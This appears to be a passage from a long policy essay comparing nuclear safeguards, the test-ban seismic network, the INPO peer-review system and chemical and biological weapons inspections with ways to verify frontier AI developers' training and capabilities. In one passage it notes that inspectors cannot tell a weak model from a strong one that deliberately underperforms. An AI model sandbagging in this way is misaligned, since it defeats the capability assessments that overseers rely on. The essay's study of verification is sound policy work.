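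A country with an Additional Protocol must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit additional places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on a nuclear site. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which may find traces of enriched uranium long after the enrichment machines are gone.

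These powers would have let inspectors into the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq's more distant sites would have been harder to find, because the protocol doesn't let inspectors search a whole country at random. The protocol is also optional, and the IAEA reports that in 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Iran followed it voluntarily under its 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021.

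### Twenty years of preparation for a treaty

Test-ban monitoring began with a dispute over what instruments could detect. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test to contain all its radioactive products. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the signals no more than 400 km away. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) adds that the Alaskan recording contained many other signals of similar size that day, which weakened even the corrected claim.

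At a 1958 conference in Geneva, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that only seismic waves could reveal a deep underground test. Britain proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. These could have identified 90% of the earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have checked the rest. The Soviet Union estimated that this would require about 20 inspections a year, while the United States expected 100. Governments never built the posts, and the 1963 test-ban treaty left underground tests legal.

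After another meeting of experts in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and their technical task was to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way to send the data and centres to analyse it. Governments could take part without first agreeing to ban tests.

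The group recommended a network of more than 50 high-quality stations, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian institute whose scientists helped run the group. Each station would routinely send a few figures about every signal, such as its arrival time and size, and would send full recordings only when someone asked about a particular event. This kept the data small enough for the telex links that weather services used. An AI monitor could follow the same pattern, requesting detailed records only when a developer's quarterly figures looked unusual.

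By 1984 the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had drafted an operations manual for the data centres and instructions for a global trial. It held the first large trial that year and the second in 1991, with experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. Both trials used data mainly from natural earthquakes, so participants could practise exchanging and analysing data without waiting for a nuclear test or accusing anyone of conducting one.

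A third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000. More than 50 countries took part, and a prototype centre in Arlington eventually received data from over 200 facilities. Its analysts listed 99,212 events, or roughly 50 a day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature during the trial, in September 1996, and the centre later transferred its software to the treaty organisation in Vienna. A prototype of the treaty's monitoring system was therefore working before the organisation had to run it.

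### Four kinds of sensor and six North Korean tests

The treaty's International Monitoring System adds three other technologies to the seismic stations. *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) describes the plan to monitor the seismic, radioactive, infrasound and hydroacoustic effects of possible explosions.

| Technology | Planned stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground |
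| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |

Seismic stations can locate an underground blast within hours, but they can't prove that it was nuclear, since a large enough chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive xenon can provide that proof if enough of the gas escapes, though the wind may take days or weeks to carry it to a detector.

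North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, when the network was only partly built. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon consistent with it. After the second test, in 2009, the network found no xenon. After the third, in 2013, a station in Japan detected some almost two months later. The seismic stations recorded all six North Korean tests clearly.

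They also recorded how much the explosions had grown. The first had a seismic magnitude of about 4.1 and the sixth, in September 2017, about 6.1. One common rule for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

This gives about a third of a kiloton for the first test and nearly 160 kilotons for the sixth. The rule is rough because depth and geology also affect the magnitude, and published estimates for the 2017 test range from about 100 kilotons to more than 200. But even the lowest of these is hundreds of times the estimate for the first test. Other countries could therefore track the growth of North Korea's secret weapons program without its permission, which nobody can yet do for a developer's internal models.

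All this happened even though the treaty is not in force. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several haven't, including the United States, China, India and North Korea. Until then, a preparatory commission runs the network, and no government can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty. The network also had limited effect on North Korea, which carried out five more tests after its first, although the Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each one.

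The monitoring network can still miss very small explosions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned in 1969 that tests below one kiloton would be hard to detect, especially if a country muffled the signal, for example by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Better instruments have since made it possible to detect smaller tests.

### Who gets to see the data

Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns. It may give its Board the information needed to judge whether a country is complying, but it cannot publish even a summary unless the Board approves and the countries concerned agree. A government can object to a particular inspector. Under the Additional Protocol, it can also arrange managed access, which lets a site hide secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking.

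If a step in a plant is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a special balance area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes into and comes out of that area without needing to examine the step itself.

The reports themselves are harder to keep secret. The Associated Press saw the restricted report on Iran in February 2026, and Bloomberg saw the next one described above the day the agency circulated it in November. AI developers should assume that anything sent to several dozen governments could leak. The inspected country may also fear that inspectors will pass information to a rival. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised efforts to protect confidential information.

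The test-ban system is much more open. In 1978 the scientists adopted the principle that all participants should receive all the data, and the treaty made this a right. Member states can receive the raw recordings and the Vienna centre's analysis. Governments, not the centre, judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they can run their own analysis if they distrust the centre's work. Countries must still protect anything they receive in confidence, and managed access would apply during an on-site inspection.

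Sharing seismic data openly carries less risk than sharing safeguards data, because seismic recordings reveal almost nothing about how a company makes its products. Public tests of released AI models could be similarly open, with anyone free to repeat the analysis. Records of how a developer automates its research are more like the inside of an enrichment plant, and would need confidentiality rules closer to the IAEA's.

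### Is AI enough like uranium?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, defends the nuclear comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield thinks governments can detect and measure the training of frontier models because it requires enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and scarce chips. They would need to watch only five to ten companies. The supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one, with only one to three manufacturers for many steps in making AI chips, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear arms control that, with the right preparations, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed.

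Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in 2023 that the nuclear model would not work for AI. The same year, Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, doubted that the IAEA was the best model to copy. The main difficulty is that inspectors can weigh plutonium but have to infer an AI model's capability from its behavior.

Much of the disagreement depends on what an inspector would count. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and an inspector can draw up a balance of computing power much like the one for plutonium. A data centre with 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in the earlier training example, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the developer's declared uses should add up to that total.

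If inspectors could measure the total with a standard error of 5%, the error would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model that may pose systemic risk. By the standards used in the plutonium example, a hidden run would have to reach about 4.6 × 10^25 operations for inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting it. So this kind of accounting could probably find a secret run at the frontier, which is Belfield's main concern, but it could easily miss a smaller one that still mattered.

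Accounting can reveal that a plant has lost 8 kg of plutonium, but it cannot reveal that somebody has copied a developer's model weights, because the developer still has the original. Inspectors can also distinguish real nuclear fuel from a dummy by measuring its radiation. They have no comparable instrument for telling a weak model from a strong one that deliberately performs badly, or for confirming that the developer has handed over its best model.

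A computing threshold also has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient, unlike the threshold for plutonium. Both IAEA glossaries set the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, and the agency has no reason to lower it every year because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. If it had to fall threefold each year, as in the earlier computing example, it would be less than 1 kg after two years.

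Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. The first condition now looks at least partly met. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so inspectors who only counted chips and training runs would have missed it. The critics are right about monitoring capability growth, even if Belfield is right that governments could track computing power to find large undeclared training runs.

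The test-ban network is a closer comparison for measuring growth, because its analysts also estimate something they can't observe directly. But an explosion produces a signal that the country testing the bomb can't switch off. A model used only inside a company may not produce one, so a monitor would still need access to the company.

An assessor with access to a developer could borrow the special balance area from nuclear safeguards. It could measure the computing power, staff and data that went into a secret training method, then test the resulting model, without learning how the method worked. This would show whether the developer was getting more progress from the same resources. It would also reveal far less to rivals than the detailed evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. To avoid repeating the mistake made in Iraq, the assessor would need to compare the declared models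 with chip purchases, electricity use and other records that a hidden project would be likely to affect.

Governments and developers could begin technical trials before agreeing on any of this. The seismologists practised on earthquakes, and an AI group could practise on released models, where testing would expose few secrets. Each developer and government institute would run the same tests on the same models and exchange the results. The seismologists had twenty years before their treaty, which is far too long for AI, but a six-month trial would be enough to show whether rival laboratories get the same scores.

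## How US nuclear plant operators monitor one another

Governments set up the IAEA and the test-ban network, whereas the companies that run American nuclear power plants have monitored one another since 1979 through a nonprofit, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it with annual dues, and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO is the best-documented case of companies in an industry agreeing to monitor one another, and its inspectors see far more of a member's daily work than any AI developer has shown a rival.

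### Why the operators formed a pact

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter set up a panel to investigate, and the industry formed INPO on the panel's recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked to other dangerous industries for lessons, found that the reaction to the accident kept the nuclear industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. Companies with no connection to Three Mile Island suffered too.

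Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the operators responded. The title refers to their realisation that one company's accident could ruin them all. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 21 companies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, and a careless 22nd company has a 1 in 100 chance. Over 40 years, a careful company has about a 0.4% chance of an accident at its own plant, but the careless company has a 33% chance of causing one that hurts everybody. A careful company would therefore gain much more from making the careless one safer than from improving its own safety.

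When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The shared interest that led plant owners to police one another also gave them a reason to keep bad news private.

### What happens in a plant evaluation

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, published in May 2026. A full review traditionally brings 18 to 25 experts to a plant, some of them from other operators. They examine operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection, training and several other areas, and watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies. They compare what they see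 with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. Between full reviews, a smaller team visits, and its size depends on how well the plant has been performing. Each plant gets either a full review or a smaller visit about every two years.

INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Staff on longer loans make up about a third of its technical workforce. A maintenance manager may therefore be questioned by someone who does the same job at another plant and can tell which explanations are plausible.

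Plants also send INPO operating data every month. American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) says the data range from the performance of single components to a plant's monthly power output and the number of events. INPO turns the data into indicators that let a company compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. A monitoring leader follows about six plants and sends each a summary twice a quarter. Plants have to share the most urgent event reports within six working days. If several plants have the same problem, INPO can issue recommendations that every member must act on.

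At the end of an evaluation, the team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. The public sees neither the rating nor the report, but INPO has traditionally revealed the ratings to the other chief executives at a private annual conference, where a poor rating is embarrassing. INPO has recently described the plant-specific details of evaluations as private, so it is unclear how much other companies see now.

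The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), receives the reports, and the results affect what members pay. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would be costly because NEIL insures only INPO members. Membership is voluntary, but INPO's influence over its members comes partly from the law. The NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1988) refers to a federal rule that requires operators to insure their own plants against damage.

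### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, badly tested INPO's authority in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter dated 11 January 1988 to a board committee of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company sent the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin 1988). The table combines Pate's chronology with NRC records.

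| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found declining performance and told the chief executive | |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Rated the plant 5 and called its standards "unacceptably low" | |
| June 1986 | | Fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors |
| October to November 1986 | Raised the rating to 4 | Sent its chairman to see the chief executive |
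| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered both reactors shut |
| August to September 1987 | Told the board committee that head office hadn't changed, and rated the plant 5 again | Rejected the company's claim that the trouble was mainly at the plant |
| August 1988 | | Announced a record fine for the company |

INPO noticed the decline 27 months before the shutdown. It also recognized that the company's senior management was as much the cause as the operators were. But management was defensive, and INPO's warnings did not lead to lasting change.

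INPO also failed to detect that operators were sleeping on duty. It had raised the plant's rating less than five months before reports of the sleeping led the NRC to shut the plant. The company's own investigators then heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. A visit by a team of evaluators is poorly suited to catching this, because operators are likely to be awake while visitors are in the room. An assessor who visits an AI developer by appointment could have the same difficulty, which is a good reason to want access to the developer's records between visits.

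The company resisted INPO even after the shutdown. When INPO presented its findings in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about these problems when he had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the interviews from its own investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. One witness described a time when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

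Trout, citing Rees, says INPO got the company's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damning information to the NRC. Judging by the correspondence, "leaking" seems to be the wrong word, at least for Pate's letter, since the company itself forwarded it and INPO had apparently asked for it to be disclosed. But INPO clearly had much more influence over the board once the reactors were shut down. Philadelphia Electric couldn't restart them without the NRC's approval, and Zech, the NRC's chairman, said this would require substantial changes at every level of the company.

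INPO identified a problem that the NRC might have missed. Pate warned the board committee that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC even though the improvements were unlikely to last. INPO was asking for more than the regulator and understood the company's management well enough to explain why, but it could not force the company to listen. The NRC's $200,000 fine hadn't been enough either. The company began to replace its nuclear managers in earnest only after it lost the use of both reactors.

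### Are the plants safer because of INPO?

American plants have improved a great deal since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output that it can produce, is above 93%. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to record lows. But emergency shutdowns (scrams) rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two unusually good years. INPO also says the industry is finding it hard to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level by 2030.

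INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because every US operator belongs to it, which leaves no American plants outside the pact for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. To separate INPO's effect from the others, a model has to assume how plants would have performed without INPO.

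INPO's narrower campaigns also provide evidence, but it is weaker than it first appears. Between 1999 and 2003, for example, serious failures of main generators doubled, and the scrams they caused rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004 and stopped when performance improved. Because INPO starts such campaigns after unusually bad years, some improvement would be likely even if the teams achieved nothing. Sending teams first to a randomly chosen half of the affected plants would have shown much more clearly whether they helped.

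INPO has probably made plants safer, because it finds specific faults and checks that members fix them. The Peach Bottom case suggests that this works best when a company's managers cooperate, and that the NRC is needed when they don't.

### The price of secrecy

INPO argues that staff speak frankly to its teams because they trust the information will stay private. Its members may not use its reports for competitive advantage and are expected to keep them out of lawsuits. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC hears about it. The NRC also receives some of INPO's data and can observe some evaluations if the plant agrees.

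Because INPO keeps its ratings and reports secret, people who live near a plant can't judge either the plant or INPO. In early 1986 Peach Bottom's neighbours had no way of knowing that INPO had just given the plant the lowest possible rating. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC to obtain reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. Researchers also can't compare INPO's ratings with what later happened at each plant. INPO could publish ratings after, say, ten years, which would let outsiders test them without discouraging many people from speaking today.

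### An INPO for AI

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes something similar for frontier developers. Governments would require the few leading companies to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a mutual that they owned together. The mutual would inspect its members, set their premiums based on what it found, and have some protection from competition law. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and that developers are unlikely to close the gap by themselves. The nuclear record supports this, since the law required operators from 1975 to share the cost of a major accident after it happened, but they created no effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

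Critics of regulation by insurance, such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point to insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The operator's liability insurance didn't prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Trout replies that a mutual has more reason than an ordinary insurer to look after the whole industry. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more.

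Kapoor objects to the nuclear comparison itself, arguing that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which cites this argument, answers that civilian power stations are a better parallel than weapons. This deals with only part of the objection, because a reactor also has clear physical limits. Its operators know what temperature is too high, while AI developers can't say with similar confidence which level of capability is unsafe. A good capability test may also become too easy within months, whereas INPO can use much the same indicators for years.

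It is also less certain that AI developers share a reputation. Rivals could have gained customers from the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. A few more such episodes might convince developers that each company's fate depends on how the others behave, although an accident that damaged only one company's sales would have the opposite effect.

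Competition is the largest difference between nuclear operators and AI developers. Electric utilities traditionally served separate areas, so an engineer from Georgia could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without giving their employer a competitive advantage. INPO says operators still share safety information now that some utilities compete, but keep data on power markets private. An AI company could hardly let a rival's researchers study its training methods. A pact among developers would therefore have to rely on an assessor's permanent staff and lose much of the expertise that INPO borrows from plant operators.

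INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include companies from China, Romania and the United Arab Emirates, so American and Chinese operators already take part in the same system of peer review. This is a promising precedent for AI, but those companies don't compete for customers, and American export controls have recently limited which documents INPO can share. Similar controls would probably be a much bigger obstacle for AI.

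Peer pressure might work in the wrong direction if developers applied it to capability growth. Every nuclear executive wants a rating of 1 and is ashamed of a 5, and fewer faults also mean fewer shutdowns, each of which costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho quotes. An AI executive who learned that a competitor's models were improving twice as fast would be more likely to envy the competitor than to disapprove. A pact should therefore keep growth figures out of any ranking and rate members on how complete, accurate and punctual their reports are, since all of them could agree to report well.

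The body that sets those ratings should also stay out of politics. INPO doesn't promote nuclear power to the public or to legislators. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, had increasingly set standards that almost any operator could meet. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission suggested oil companies might copy INPO, but only "as a supplement to government oversight".

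The NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections, which may soon show how well INPO works with less of that oversight. The NRC is doing so partly because its chairman, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's own safety culture so strong. Nieh calls INPO's methods "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, several of them Silicon Valley startups that have never run a plant, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another of the nine, Oklo, which is backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year, while an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. AI has many companies like these, and a careless one could stay outside a voluntary pact. Trout's insurance requirement would bring such companies in if it applied to every developer above a certain capability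 and a regulator could stop those that refused.

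## Inspecting private industry for chemical and biological weapons

INPO inspects companies that have chosen to join it, but chemical companies must accept inspections once their government joins the Chemical Weapons Convention. This treaty took effect in April 1997 and bans chemical weapons altogether. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit ordinary commercial plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons. Governments tried to write similar inspection rules for biological weapons between 1995 and 2001 but failed, partly because the United States feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets.

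### What a plant has to declare

Many chemicals that can kill people also have commercial uses. Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger as weapons and their commercial use. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because the same equipment could make chemical weapons. The limits and times in the table come from the UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British companies.

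| Group | Example | Yearly amount that makes a plant liable to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
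| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Companies must declare Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and other organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, at lower thresholds than those for routine inspection. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) gives a reporting threshold of 30 tonnes for Schedule 3, so a plant that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year has to report it but won't receive a routine inspection.

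The OPCW can't visit every plant often. By June 2014, its inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. The OPCW has usually planned 241 industry inspections a year, but only 200 in each of 2024 and 2025. Even at 241 a year, visiting 5,000 sites once would take about 21 years, so the OPCW concentrates on the riskier ones.

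### One inspection, from notice to report

Suppose a British factory makes two tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical, and sites that make more than one tonne of it can be inspected. The factory declares its output every year to the UK National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty. The OPCW uses an algorithm to choose which sites to inspect, based on the risk suggested by their declarations and the date of their last inspection. On average, each British Schedule 2 site has been inspected once every three or four years.

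When the OPCW chooses the factory, it gives at least 48 hours' notice, and British officials phone the company immediately. Two to four inspectors fly in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. Officials meet them at the airport and check their passports, written mandate and equipment, which travels in sealed bags. The inspectors must reach the factory within 12 hours of landing.

The site's managers start the inspection with a briefing of up to three hours, because companies don't declare their manufacturing processes and the inspectors know little about the site. The managers also provide a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it. After a tour, the inspectors agree on a plan with the company, examine the plant and go through its records. They check that the company's declaration is accurate, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody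 is diverting listed chemicals to weapons.

The inspectors have automatic access to specified areas of the declared plant, but not to the whole site. Global Affairs Canada tells companies that they may black out sensitive information in their records and screen off or close parts of the process. Government officials stay with the inspectors throughout. In Singapore, these officials act as intermediaries between the inspectors and the company, which gets back every document it provided, according to Singapore Customs.

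At the end of an inspection, the inspectors have up to 24 hours on site to write their preliminary findings, which the team leader and a government representative sign. The final report arrives within ten days for comment, according to India's National Authority for the CWC. The OPCW (2015) template for this report has four confidentiality markings, from "unclassified" to "highly protected". For a small mistake, the US Commerce Department sends the company a letter listing what it needs to fix, such as an incorrect declaration, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

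This arrangement protects secrets partly by keeping inspection reports from the public. A government can learn that a plant passed, but people who live near the plant usually can't read the report.

### The inspection nobody has requested

A government that suspects cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, even an undeclared one. Under the treaty's rules, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected country gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It may then dispute the site's boundary with the inspectors, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. At an undeclared site, five days can therefore pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

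During that time the inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples from just outside the boundary. They can't search people who leave.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit laboratory analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the inspectors don't learn what else is in a sample. It can also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. But if the host hides something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

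No government has requested a challenge inspection. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but didn't ask for an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

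Countries are probably reluctant to request challenge inspections for political reasons. A request is a formal accusation, and the accuser has to describe its suspicions and the information behind them, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The accused country gets five days' warning, which makes the inspectors more likely to find nothing, and it can then claim to be innocent. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation, because Britain and other countries have run exercises with the OPCW, and the OPCW announced on 1 August 2001 that a trial challenge inspection in the United States had ended.

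That trial finished a week after the United States had rejected inspections for biological weapons.

### Six years of talks on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) describes how the Soviet Union and Iraq hid weapons programmes behind legitimate commercial activity, undetected by treaty monitoring. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then employed more than 65,000 people in its programme at over 50 facilities. Iraq had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it when it made biological weapons.

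Government experts studied 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993. In January 1995 a negotiating group chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Toth began work on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. By November 1998 its draft contained 3,200 areas of disagreement. Toth replaced the disputed passages with compromises in the spring of 2001. Under his text, countries would declare certain facilities, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

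On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". His speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), is the fullest account of the American objections.

Mahley's first objection was that the system would catch very little. Making the ingredients of chemical weapons requires recognisable plants, and economics limits how many there are. But almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare only some of these facilities, and inspectors would visit only some of the declared ones. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have provided useful, accurate or complete information.

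Mahley also thought that inspectors would learn too much. They could infer the size of a company's market from its factory's capacity, and the reasons for the factory's efficiency from the layout of its equipment. A company that covered all of this up would look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. Biodefence laboratories had a similar problem, because a full declaration could help an enemy and a partial one would leave room to hide a weapons programme. Mahley also complained that some countries wanted to delete the protections for commercial secrets and end existing export controls. Given such demands, the talks might well have failed even without him.

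Pearson, Dando and Sims note in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating countries had backed Toth's text of the protocol in the two days before Mahley spoke. The Arms Control Association considered the text generous to the United States on every point Washington had called critical.

Supporters also saw visits mainly as a deterrent. A 1996 European Union paper, which Pearson quotes, accepted that a visit was unlikely to find concrete evidence of a weapon. But a government hiding weapons work would like the cover of a legitimate site, where it can obtain equipment and expertise without attracting attention, and short-notice visits would make that cover risky.

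A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 of them, and receives 100 visits a year. If a secret programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors have a 1% chance of visiting its site in a given year. If it is at a declared site, they have a 20% chance, which rises to 67% over five years. Visits would be almost useless for finding a hidden laboratory but could drive a weapons programme out of a declared factory. This would have been useful against the Soviet Union and Iraq, which hid their programmes at sites of that kind.

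The supporters didn't get to test this. According to the Acronym Institute (2001), the group broke up in August without agreeing even on its final report. In December the United States called for ending the group's mandate, and a year later the treaty's members settled for annual meetings on other subjects.

### What practice inspections found

Governments can find out whether inspections expose trade secrets by trying them, and several did so before Mahley's speech. Britain ran four practice inspections at biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine plants. The United Kingdom's *BTWC Practice Compliance Inspection (PCI) Programme* (1994) concluded that commercial confidentiality was hardly ever an insurmountable obstacle. When a company couldn't show inspectors something directly, the inspectors could usually get what they needed another way. Records were most important where the company had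 restricted physical access. The main burden on the companies was the time it took from senior managers.

The British report found that even when equipment is covered, pieces of information that are harmless separately can add up to a commercially sensitive picture. It also recommended analysing samples on site, since a sample that leaves the building may reveal more than the inspectors set out to learn.

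Pearson describes other trials with similar results. Australian inspectors checked randomly chosen production records at a biotechnology company and concluded that this could be done without disrupting production or jeopardising confidential information. A British and Brazilian team visited the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo and gained a much better understanding of the site without harming any commercial interest. At a Canadian defence laboratory, the most effective method was to compare different sets of data.

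The trials are good evidence about secrecy and much weaker evidence about detection. The hosts had agreed to take part, and the reports don't describe anyone trying to hide a violation. The Australian team believed that routine inspections would create "a substantial risk of discovery", but its trial could not show that. In a more demanding trial, the host would have tried to hide a mock weapons project from the inspectors.

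The United States had little evidence of its own from companies. A 1999 law required the government to hold trial inspections at industrial, academic and government sites, but industry scientists who worked with CSIS, a Washington think tank, said in 2004 that both the Clinton and Bush administrations had ignored it. These scientists, who had more than 330 years of experience between them, openly doubted the claim that the treaty could not be verified. They proposed five-day trials in which companies could redact confidential data unrelated to compliance.

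They did not think it would be easy. One of them, Will Carpenter, had represented the American chemical industry when governments negotiated the chemical treaty. On a scale where the difficulty of monitoring nuclear weapons was 1, he put chemical weapons at 10 to 100 and biological weapons at 100 to 1,000. But American chemical companies had hosted trial inspections during those negotiations, which helped convince industry and government that inspections were effective and tolerable. Mahley may have been right about detection, but he rejected the protocol's protections for companies even though the trials that could have shown whether those protections worked had not been held.

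### What would carry over to AI

In an AI laboratory, as in a biological one, the same staff and equipment can produce something harmless or something dangerous, and a visitor can't tell which by looking. Mahley's objection about the number of sites is much weaker for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an assessor could visit all of them every quarter instead of choosing a few at random.

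His objection about secrets is stronger. Competitors gain nothing from learning that a plant doesn't make sarin, but a finding that a developer's unreleased model can do tasks twice as long as the last one could is itself a commercial secret, as are the model's weights and training methods. The evidence behind the finding can be even more valuable, which is why Anthropic removed so much of it from METR's report.

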